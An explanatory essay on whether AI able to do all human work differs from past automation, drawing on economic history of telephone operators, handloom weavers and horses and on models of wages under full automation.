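# AI that could replace human labour in general: how it differs from earlier automation, and whether the public should have a say

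## What universal labour-replacing AI means and how the argument runs

Universal labour-replacing AI is artificial intelligence, with robots where the work is physical, that could do all paid human work without human help. Nobody has built it. Earlier machines were more limited. The mechanical telephone exchange, for example, could only connect calls, which operators had done by plugging cords into a switchboard. An operator who lost a job to it could look for work as a typist or a shop assistant, because no improvement to a telephone exchange would enable it to do those jobs. If the machine could also learn those jobs, and any occupation people invent later, about as fast as the operator could and for less money, the operator would have no other occupation to move to.

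Because of that difference, some people argue that society should treat such AI differently from ordinary automation, and that the public should have a say before anyone builds it. The question is practical because at least one start-up, Mechanize, says it aims to automate all work.

### Tasks, jobs and the word "all"

A task is a unit of work, such as checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Jobs often include more tasks than outsiders think. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson gives the example of radiologists, for whom a US occupational database lists twenty-seven tasks, including reading mammograms and comforting worried patients. Automation means that a machine takes over a task a person did before. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person more productive at work they still do, as a bulldozer does for someone who used to dig with a shovel.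 Most inventions do some of each, which is why Brynjolfsson doubts that any official could sort them into the two categories in advance.

Universal labour-replacing AI is the extreme case of automation, in which AI could do all human work, including work that nobody has thought of yet. A percentage of existing tasks is therefore a poor measure of it. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs as a threshold for AI that transforms the economy, but Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, point out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. People kept working because new tasks appeared. In a thought experiment of Brynjolfsson's, Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, builds machines to do every job of his time. The Greeks get limitless clay pots and well-mended carts, but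 none of the goods that later inventions brought. Those machines would not be universal in the sense meant here, because they could not learn to fly an aeroplane.

It is hard to know whether a machine could do jobs that do not yet exist. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat work as made of very small "atomistic" tasks that never change, and suppose that new occupations only recombine them. Prompt engineering, the trade of writing instructions for AI systems, combines things people did long before: deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result, judging it and perhaps trying again. On this view, a machine that has mastered the small tasks can also do the future jobs. Korinek and Suh assume this rather than measure it, and the skill of combining the tasks may turn out to be the hard part.

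### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Several common terms come close to this idea without quite matching it. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" makes this different from replacing human labour in general, because some work would remain and people could in principle move into it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the wording leaves open which tasks count and how much "most" is. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission without defining AGI (Altman, 2026).

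Economists who model the end of labour define AGI in terms of all tasks rather than most. Korinek and Suh define it as the ability of AI to perform "all tasks that humans can perform", which is the closest of the usual definitions to universal labour-replacing AI. But they sometimes refer only to cognitive tasks, so including physical work requires a further assumption. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) assumes that robots able to do any physical work will follow soon after AGI. Someone who doubts that can believe in AGI and still think that plumbers' jobs are safe for a good while.

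"Transformative AI" has the least settled meaning of these terms, so predictions of it can refer to different things. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, meant AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. As Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal observe, that is an effect on the world, whereas AGI is an ability. According to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a later version of their paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), counts AI as transformative if it increases productivity growth by at least three to five times the historical average. AI might conceivably meet that threshold by speeding up research while most people kept their jobs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the term much more strictly, for machines that, unaided, do every economically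 valuable task better than people. The paper places this somewhat above AGI because the ability must also be widely useful in the economy.

Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, requires more intellectual ability than replacing labour does. A system that did every job about as well as an ordinary employee, for less money, would replace workers without being superintelligent. One that outperformed every scholar but could not make a hotel bed would not replace the cleaning staff. Replacing labour in general depends on the breadth of tasks a system can do. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report a related finding by the economist Ben Jones that, for innovation, covering many tasks matters more than superintelligence at a few.

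### Being able to do all work and actually doing it

People would not necessarily stop working as soon as such a system appeared. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which also uses the stronger definition of transformative AI, says the machines would fully automate human labour only "if implemented".

Korinek gives eight reasons why people might go on working after machines can do everything. Four are obstacles that could fade as the technology improves and society adapts. Firms need time to build and install the machines. Much know-how is unwritten, and a machine would need practice to pick it up. Many customers distrust machines, so for some years a doctor might serve as a "human veneer" on an AI's diagnosis. The law requires judges, legislators and company officers to be natural persons. The other four reasons have more to do with what people want from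 one another. Parents may prefer a human to look after their child, however good the robot; football fans want to watch human players; many religions need humans to perform their rites; and somebody has to judge whether AI is acting in line with human values.

Korinek expects many of these niches to shrink too. Korinek and Suh see more promise in deliberately reserving some jobs for people, such as priest or judge. In their model, enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

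If a society could reliably build such AI and then hold back from using it, the public could decide at the point of deployment. Those who want an earlier decision have to show that use tends to follow by itself once the AI is built. Competition is the most likely reason it would. Korinek expects firms under the strongest competitive pressure to adopt machines fastest, so consultants and car workers would lose their jobs sooner than government employees.

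### The argument

With the terms in place, the argument runs like this:

1. Past automation was partial. Machines took over particular tasks and left people others to move to.
2. Universal labour-replacing AI would be general. It could also do the work to which people would otherwise move, so the usual recovery would fail.
3. Nobody could undo the step, or only at a prohibitive cost.
4. It would change the standing of nearly everyone, meaning their income, their bargaining power and their political leverage (the power to make rulers heed them).
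5. So society should treat it apart from ordinary automation, and the public should have a say before anyone builds it.

The first four premises are empirical claims, though evidence can settle some more easily than others. Premise 1 is about history. Premise 2 combines a forecast about machines with an economic claim about what follows from it. Premises 3 and 4 are predictions about whole societies, which nobody can test by experiment beforehand. The fifth claim is moral and serves as the conclusion, but it depends on a principle the first four do not supply, that people should have a part in decisions that change their position deeply and permanently.

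The argument would not be much weaker even if Premise 1 were partly wrong. If historians showed that some earlier machine had left a whole class of workers with no other work to move into, the case for worrying about a machine that did this to everyone would, if anything, be stronger.

The argument fails without premise 2, and the labour economist David Autor disputes the fear behind that premise. Autor (2024) argues that birth rates have fallen so far that, without a major change in immigration policy, the United States and other rich countries will run short of workers before they run short of jobs. This is a good reply to predictions of mass unemployment from AI that can do only some tasks. It is much weaker against a machine that could fill the vacancies too, so the dispute depends on whether such a machine is possible, and how soon.

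Without premise 3, the public might still deserve a say, but it could wait, watch and change course later. The requirement that it have a say "before anyone builds it" therefore depends almost entirely on irreversibility. Premise 4 explains why the matter concerns the whole public and not just the firms and workers involved. If generous payments and strong constitutions kept people secure and powerful without work, the case for a special procedure might be weaker, even if the change were permanent. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that replacing human labour could weaken both people's direct control, through votes and purchases, and their indirect influence.

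One could also accept the first four premises and reject the fifth. There was no referendum on the steam engine, and a person might think that inventors don't need the public's permission, or that elected governments should decide in the ordinary way. At present neither the public nor its representatives decide much. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* says that how AI gets built is up to "a small group of technologists". Altman himself writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not just from AI labs, but he does not say whether those decisions include whether to build AGI at all.

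### The worry from Ricardo to the "Turing Trap"

In 1821 the English economist David Ricardo wrote in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that he no longer believed labour-saving machines benefit every class. His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £13,000 goes on wages each year. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine. The next year only £5,500 remains for wages, and many of the workers are redundant. The capitalist still makes the same £2,000 profit as before, so he has no reason to hesitate.

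Ricardo did not want governments to discourage machinery, because he thought capital might move abroad and employ nobody at home. Capital that stayed would always employ somebody, he reasoned, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". That would no longer hold with universal labour-replacing AI. Ricardo had considered such a possibility in a letter of June 1821 to the economist J. R. McCulloch, now in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*. If machines did all the work of labour, he wrote, "there would be no demand for labour", and only capitalists who could buy or hire a machine would be able to consume anything.

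John Maynard Keynes was far more optimistic. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he used "technological unemployment" to mean the unemployment that results when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would rise between four and eight times in a century, and thought a fifteen-hour week might share out the remaining work. He dreaded the leisure, because people had trained themselves for so long to strive, but he did not discuss who would own the machines.

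In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared workers with horses. Tractors had first reduced and then ended the horse's role in farming, and Leontief expected the human role in production to shrink in the same way. Korinek also uses horses to respond to the hope that people will always keep a comparative advantage, meaning some work at which they fall least far behind the machines. He notes that horses still have a comparative advantage, yet the combustion engine greatly reduced their economic value.

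Brynjolfsson's essay is about people, who, unlike horses, have political power to lose. Its title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and Brynjolfsson thinks researchers have focused too much on imitation. When machines augment people, people remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the proceeds, but when machines replace them, their income depends on whoever controls the technology. Brynjolfsson grants that a fully automated economy could still spread its output widely, but the recipients "would be in a weak bargaining position" if the owners later decided to keep more. Concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, and the majority may then have no way to improve their situation. This equilibrium is the trap in the essay's title, and it gives premise 3 a mechanism that Ricardo's chapter lacks.

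Brynjolfsson's precedent is free trade. Economists proposed that the winners should compensate the losers, but the winners broke the bargain as they gained power. By Brynjolfsson's account, though, the losers' anger helped to bring back tariffs, so they still had some influence. It is less clear that people could do the same once nobody needed their work. Brynjolfsson also does not go on to premise 5. He does not want to slow technology down, and proposes instead to remove the incentives that favour automation over augmentation, such as US tax rules that treat wages more harshly than income from capital.

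## Why earlier automation did not run out of work for people

Machines have been taking over people's tasks since the Industrial Revolution, and most adults in rich countries still have jobs. In an influential explanation, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat the economy as a long list of tasks that either people or machines can do. Whether a new machine is good or bad for workers depends on what happens to the whole list, not just the tasks the machine takes over.

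### How new work makes up for lost work

Automation's immediate effect is to displace workers. When a firm hands a task to a machine, it no longer needs the people who did that task, and demand for labour falls. If nothing else happened, every invention that automated a task would leave people with less work.

But the machine also makes a product cheaper, which raises demand for labour. Economists call this the productivity effect. A firm that sells more of the cheaper product needs more people for the tasks the machine can't do, and customers who save money on it buy other things, which also take labour to produce. British cotton is the classic case. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. People still had to weave the cheaper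 yarn into cloth by hand, and many former spinners became weavers.

The creation of new tasks is the other force that works in people's favour. Economists call its effect on labour demand the reinstatement effect, because it puts people back into production. When machines displaced a huge share of the American workforce from farming, growing industries needed people for new occupations, and clerical jobs multiplied in services and manufacturing, according to a Project Syndicate commentary. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, consider new tasks a more powerful counterweight to automation than the productivity effect. The productivity effect can raise wages, but new tasks also tend to raise the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers.

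In the simplest version of the model, tasks are numbered from oldest to newest. Machines do the older ones up to a point *I*, and people do the rest up to the newest task, *N*. If every task receives the same share of total spending, and the whole list has a length of one, the labour share is *N* − *I*, the fraction of tasks that people do. The average wage is that fraction multiplied by output per worker.

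Suppose people do all ten tasks in an economy and receive its total income of 100, or 10 per task. Machines then take over three tasks, and total income rises to 120.

| | Tasks people do | Labour share | Total income | Paid to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Machines take over three tasks | 7 of 10 | 70% | 120 | 84 |
| Two new tasks join the list | 9 of 12 | 75% | 120 | 90 |
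| Or: two new tasks replace two that machines did | 9 of 10 | 90% | 120 | 108 |

Displacement costs the workers 30. The productivity effect gives them back 14, because each of their seven remaining tasks now earns 12 instead of 10. They are still worse off in an economy that has grown by a fifth, and would need growth of about 43% to break even without new tasks. Two new tasks help, though how much depends on whether they lengthen the list or push old tasks off it. The simplest model assumes that they push old tasks off, as in the last row. (New tasks would normally raise total income as well, which the table ignores.)

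In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, new tasks appear partly because displacement makes labour cheap, which makes it more profitable to invent things for people to do. The economic historian Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calls this a "self-correction" feature of the model, which stabilises jobs and pay under many circumstances but not all. The correction can also be slow. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that displaced people may lack the skills the new tasks require, and that firms may automate too fast.

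### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Until recently, nobody had measured new work directly over a long period. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) did so for the United States in *New Frontiers*, using the index that helps Census Bureau staff classify the job titles people write on their forms. When staff keep coming across a title that fits nowhere, their managers can add it to the index. The researchers compared successive editions and discarded titles that were just rewordings to list the new titles of each decade. Airplane designers and tattooers first appeared in the 1950 edition, mental-health counselors in 1970, and wind turbine technicians in 2010.

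"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The 60% figure is approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. The researchers assume that if a third of an occupation's titles are new, a third of its workers hold them. When they checked this method against the full records of the 1940 census, they found that the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one, so 60% may be somewhat too high. Some new titles also describe work that is only slightly different from older work, or not new at all. A solar electrician is an electrician with some extra expertise, and sommeliers existed long before their title was added to the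 index in 2010. Still, even if the true share were well below 60%, a great many people would be working in specialities that hardly anyone practised in 1940.

The researchers also asked where the new titles came from, which matters more for the argument about AI. They compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed in an occupation, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. Augmentation here includes inventions behind new products and services. New titles appeared where augmentation patents were common. Automation patents did not bring new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations they affected. To test whether the inventions were the cause, the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents,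 and they found the same pattern.

So new work seems to come from other kinds of invention and from growing demand, not from automation itself. Import competition from China slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it hit, while changes in the population's age structure sped it up in some personal services. People could easily think that automation creates new work automatically, because the same occupations tended to get inventions that automated work and inventions that created it at about the same time.

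The balance between automation and the creation of new work has become less favourable to workers. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while the effect of augmentation has not grown to match, though they warn that their measures are too rough to settle this. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo reach a similar conclusion from industry data. They attribute slower employment growth over the preceding three decades to faster displacement of workers by automation, weaker creation of new tasks for them, and slower productivity growth.

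### Telephone operators

The mechanical telephone exchange is unusually helpful for studying what happens to the people whose tasks a machine takes, which national figures can't show. It replaced one specific job quickly, and at different dates in different cities. In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young women. By 1940 mechanical exchanges served more than half of the American network.

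*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 inhabitants, of which 261 had switched to dial telephones by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities before and after the switch, and with similar cities that switched later or never did. The number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% almost at once. Operator jobs had been about 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mainly hired. Because turnover was high, Feigenbaum and Gross think the loss may have closed off a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the largest age groups.

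The young women who entered the labour market afterwards were about as likely to have a job as before. Their employment rate, around 40%, changed by 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error is fairly wide, and Feigenbaum and Gross can't quite rule out, at the usual levels of confidence, that employment fell by as much as the number of lost operator jobs. But they also found other work replacing those jobs, as more young women became typists and secretaries, on similar pay, or took lower-paid work in restaurants.

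The productivity effect can't explain much of this, because dial telephones brought only small productivity gains. Typing wasn't new either, but most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. In an earlier version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that businesses found new uses for workers who had become plentiful. New-task creation can therefore mean that existing work spreads to new industries. It also depends on economic conditions, since the losses tended to outweigh the new jobs in cities dominated by manufacturing, and where the Great Depression had left demand weak.

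The women who were already operators when their exchange switched did worse. Many changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next. Ten years on, these women were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would have been without the switch. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

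In a survey at the time, the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor questioned 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities a year later. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in places such as shops, offices and factories. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found new jobs had been unemployed for a while and then earned less than before.

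A city could recover within about a decade from losing one of the main jobs for young women. But much of that recovery came from people who had never been telephone operators finding jobs, and it did little for a woman of thirty who had expected a career at the switchboard.

### Handloom weavers

British handloom weavers waited much longer, and most never saw their trade recover. They gained from automation at first, because cheap machine-spun yarn raised demand for weaving. By Allen's figures, their number grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and for some twenty years they earned far more than building labourers. Allen argues that these high wages made it profitable to develop even a fairly crude machine to replace them. Between about 1815 and 1845, the share of cotton cloth woven on power looms rose from 5% to 95%.

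Acemoglu and Johnson report that the weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Power looms can hardly account for all of that fall, since they still made only a small part of the cloth in 1815. Weaving was easy to learn, and the good years had drawn thousands of people into the trade. The looms then removed any prospect of recovery. Allen dates the collapse in wages somewhat later, to the 1820s, and the collapse in employment to the 1830s and 1840s.

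Acemoglu and Johnson write in a newspaper-style essay, *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, that most of the weavers did not go into the new weaving factories, which needed few workers and offered long hours under strict discipline. The rest of the economy also did not create enough good jobs, at least until the railways took off in the 1830s. With few alternatives, hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed at their looms for less and less money.

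The wider economy did eventually recover. Allen places the start of the general rise in British real wages around the 1840s and thinks new, more productive jobs were probably the immediate cause. Acemoglu and Johnson say new tasks became widespread only after about 1850. They partly blame politics for the delay, because workers could not legally bargain as a group and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The recovery came too late for a weaver who was thirty in 1815. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and co-authors, who note that by many estimates wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to catch up with productivity.

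The operators' experience and more recent evidence suggest that this problem continued after early capitalism, even with trade unions and unemployment insurance. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative says that automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected.

### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Economists often answer fears about automation by pointing to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. People make the same mistake when they assume that immigrants, or older workers who put off retirement, must take jobs from others.

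The belief that there is a fixed amount of work is wrong, and the history of new job titles is good evidence against it. People's wants are not fixed, and when one thing becomes cheap, they spend the money they save on something else. Someone who counted the jobs in American farming in 1850 and subtracted those that tractors and harvesters would later take over would have wrongly predicted mass unemployment. Economists have sometimes reasoned this way too. Autor and colleagues criticize most research on technology and jobs for treating the set of human tasks as "finite and static".

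The idea that there is a fixed amount of work is a fallacy, but that doesn't mean employment will recover quickly after automation or that the people who lost their jobs will benefit. Hand-loom weavers were right to expect that power looms would ruin them. Good pay isn't guaranteed either, since an economy can have plenty of work at low wages.

Pointing out the lump of labour fallacy does not refute the argument that AI could replace human labour in general, because that argument does not assume a fixed amount of work. Someone can believe that human wants are endless, that AI will lead to thousands of new occupations, and that machines will do the work in those occupations too. The fallacy concerns how much work there will be, which is a separate question from whether people or machines will do it. Until now, the second question has rarely needed separate attention because only people could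 do most new kinds of work.

### The condition behind every recovery

In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines take over one sector after another, and the products of those sectors become cheap. People then spend a growing part of their income on whatever still needs human labour, and its relative price rises. Labour can therefore keep a fairly stable share of income even though it does fewer and fewer things. The economist Francois (2019), discussing this model in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, writes that this works only "provided there remain some things that humans can do better than machines", and new tasks don't help if machines outdo people at those as well.

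"Better" has to include cost, because employers compare cost as well as quality. A machine that can do a task but costs more than a person does not displace anyone, as was true of the power loom until weavers' wages rose and inventors improved it. People can also keep a task that machines do well by accepting lower pay, as the weavers did for decades. So the condition is that there must be work that other people will pay for and that machines either cannot do or cannot do as cheaply. For a recovery worth having, that work must also pay enough to live on.

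Each recovery described above depended on there being work that machines could not yet do. Spinners could become weavers because no machine could yet weave profitably. People who left mechanised farms could work in offices because no machine could handle the paperwork. Operators could move to jobs that the exchange could not do. The weavers suffered because, for a generation, too little such work was within their reach, although it still existed in the economy.

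Acemoglu and Restrepo define a new task as one in which labour has a comparative advantage, so the creation of new tasks helps workers by assumption. That is reasonable in a model of the past two centuries, when such tasks kept appearing. In the model, these tasks restore demand for labour, but that is no independent reason to expect that inventors will always find more of them.

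## What happens to wages when every task can be automated

Several economic models cover the case where machines can do the new tasks as well as the old ones, and the two most complete give seemingly opposite results for pay. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Both models end with almost the same equation for the economy, and in both, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero once machines can do everything. Their wage results differ mostly because they compare later wages with different starting points.

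### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh rank all the small tasks that make up human work by complexity. They prefer to measure complexity by how much computation a machine needs to do the task. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet is near the bottom, and walking over uneven ground is much higher, though people find it easy. Machines can do every task below a certain frontier as well as people can, and only people can do the tasks above it. The frontier moves up the ranking as computing improves. The economy needs all the tasks together, so having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

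When the frontier moves, the productivity effect and the displacement effect pull wages in opposite directions. Machines spread to more tasks, which raises output, while people crowd into fewer tasks and become less scarce. Eventually so few human-only tasks remain that some people have to work at tasks machines also do. From that point a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns, and total output is

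*Y* = *A*(*K* + *L*)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the number of workers and *A* the output of one unit of either.

The table applies these equations to an economy with ten units of capital per worker. Tasks are as hard to substitute for one another as in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Output and wages are in multiples of *A*.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
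|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks. When they can do 91%, it has fallen by nearly four fifths from its peak, even though only people can do the other 9%. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wages also rise at first and then lose the whole gain if the stock of capital does not grow.

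In reality, capital grows, because automation makes machines more profitable and so people save more and build more of them. That makes workers scarcer again in the tasks only people can do. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital grows compared with how fast automation advances. In the long run, they depend largely on whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit.

If there are always some tasks left that only people can do, wages can keep rising, but only if automation is slow enough. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, and output and wages both rise by roughly 2% a year forever. Wages would rise faster if automation were somewhat faster. With the values used in the simulations, wage growth peaks at 18% a year when 9% of the remaining tasks are automated annually. It falls to 6% when 15% are automated, and if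 more than 18% are automated, capital can't accumulate fast enough and wages collapse. These growth rates are so high because the simulations assume that a unit of capital produces half its own value every year. They illustrate how wages depend on the speed of automation and are not forecasts.

If the complexity of tasks has a limit, perhaps because the human brain can only do so much computation, automation eventually reaches the last task. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening after twenty years and after five, the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in May 2023. In the slower case, wages rise a little and then collapse before the twenty years are up. In the faster case, they collapse after about three years. With the simulations' starting values, the wage falls from about 1.40 to 0.50, a loss of almost two thirds, in an economy that goes on to grow by 18% a year. Saving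 more would not prevent this. While machines still cannot do some tasks, extra capital makes the people who do them more valuable, but after full automation it competes with people in every task.

In a mixed scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but harder ones always remain. Wages collapse as in the faster case, then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. A sudden fall in wages would therefore not prove that human work was running out.

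Nobody knows whether the complexity of human work has a limit. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, is drawn to the idea that it has none, partly because many people now do narrow versions of work that once belonged to a "scribe" or a "philosopher". But Nottingham also passes on a reply from the economist Phil Trammell, that as long as people earn high wages, firms have a reason to invest in automating whatever those people still do. Korinek and Suh leave this out, since wages do not affect how fast their automation frontier moves. On Allen's account, this has happened before, when weavers' high pay made the power loom worth developing.

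### Jobs reserved for people

In Korinek and Suh's model, the "nostalgic jobs" that a society keeps for people, such as priest or judge, support wages just as well as tasks that no machine can do. Korinek and Suh also imagine a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible in the twenty-year scenario. It does nothing for the first fourteen years, then holds automation back so that wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy produces almost none of what it could have.

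Jobs like these may not stay reserved for humans. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, it could become hard to defend having humans decide cases. Reserving the priesthood for humans would be hard to enforce if a robot priest could pass for a person, if necessary by making a few deliberate mistakes.

Another difficulty is that the model requires a lot of reserved work. In it, every worker can do any task, so reserving some tasks raises everyone's pay. A real country has few posts for judges and priests, and if those were the only reserved jobs, many people would compete for them. Demand for the reserved work must also grow as people get richer. If a country became ten times richer but held no more trials than before, it would have no particular reason to pay its judges ten times as much.

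### A worker's value in compute

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without either more of it or an endless rise in its price. Producing food and energy and doing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, because growth can continue without more of it. His examples include hospitality, crafts and the work of judges.

The model assumes that some finite amount of compute is enough to do any kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Compute includes the energy and machinery that physical work requires. Restrepo applies the first assumption even to work that seems to need a human touch. Such work just needs more compute if the human touch is hard to make up for. He asks whether patients would really insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless system that knew them perfectly and was available at any hour.

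Under these premises, machines end up doing every bottleneck task, though people may do some of this work alongside them. If one such task were left entirely to people, their contribution would stay the same while machines produced more and more of everything else. The shortage would make the task increasingly valuable, until it became profitable to use compute for it.

The equation for output follows in a few steps, which are easiest to see if all work is bottleneck work. A person who does a task saves the compute that a machine would have used for it, and that compute can go elsewhere. It is as if the economy owned that much more compute. Workers contribute most in whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replace, so Restrepo measures each worker's skill by that amount. If *H* is the total for all workers and *Q* is the actual supply of compute, the economy in effect has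 one resource, *Q* + *H*. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the resources give twice the output. Then

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *A* is the output from one unit of compute. In a competitive market a worker earns what their work adds, which is *A* times the compute that would replace them. Nobody will pay more, because a machine would then be cheaper. The labour share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), and it tends to zero as *Q* grows.

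If ten workers can each do the work of one unit of compute, and a unit produces $100 of goods a day, then the workers and ten units of compute together produce $2,000 a day. The workers receive $1,000, or half. With 990 units, output is $100,000 a day and the workers still receive $1,000, which is now 1%. Each worker earns $100 a day in both cases. Before AGI, additional machines tend to raise wages because people are still needed to complete the work. In this example, compute can do the work without people, so adding more makes the economy fifty times larger but leaves wages unchanged.

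The limit on wages also applies to supplementary work. A musician may keep their job forever, but only because it pays less than the compute needed to replace them would cost.

The labour share might take a long time to fall that far. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second (a 2023 figure) and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those numbers, a billion workers are worth at least ten thousand times as much as all that compute, so computing power would have to expand enormously before the labour share became tiny. Restrepo also cites a long-run possibility of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the contribution of human work negligible by comparison.

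### Comparative advantage and the horse

People will always have a comparative advantage in something, but this guarantees little about their wages. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties produce the most when each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that having a comparative advantage did little for horses.

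Suppose that in a day a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but each acre ploughed means five fewer ton-miles hauled if the horse does it and ten fewer if the tractor does, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. When the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul ten more ton-miles, so the horse's work has value. But if those ten ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

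A person's wage after AGI would be positive for the same reason, since their work frees compute for something else. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle also doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains, so labour's share could still shrink. Restrepo adds that it doesn't even guarantee that people will have a field in which only they work. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, the larger one may produce both goods and set their prices.

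Econlib suggests that very cheap compute would push wages towards zero. That doesn't quite follow from Restrepo's model, in which the price of compute settles at *A* because more compute is always useful for something. A particular worker's pay would fall if machines became more efficient at that worker's job than at everything else.

Leontief's warning that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses looked wrong for decades, and the earlier history of horses helps explain why. When canals let a horse pull about fifty times as much, some observers expected horses to lose their work, but cheaper transport led people to send far more goods. Railways then replaced long-distance coaches. Between Liverpool and Manchester, daily coaches fell from twenty-nine to one in three years. Yet people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in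 English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine was different because it eventually could do nearly all of a horse's jobs. By 1960 the United States had 85% fewer horses than at the peak.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why people should fare better than horses did. One is that people and AI are not perfect substitutes. An AI might do the work of a thousand programmers but of only two economists, which leaves room for people to specialise. But Restrepo's model allows for these differences, and although people in it do specialise, the cost of the compute that would replace them still limits their pay.

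Tabarrok's next reason is better. People can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. In Korinek and Suh's model too, wages can rise again after a collapse if AI speeds up research and so raises *A*. But the technology has to help people, not just the machines competing with them. In a simple model from the discussion under the LessWrong post, wages fall unless the technology people work with improves at least a third as fast as fully automated production. If automated production improved by 10% a year and the technology people work with improved by the usual 1% or 2%, wages would fall.

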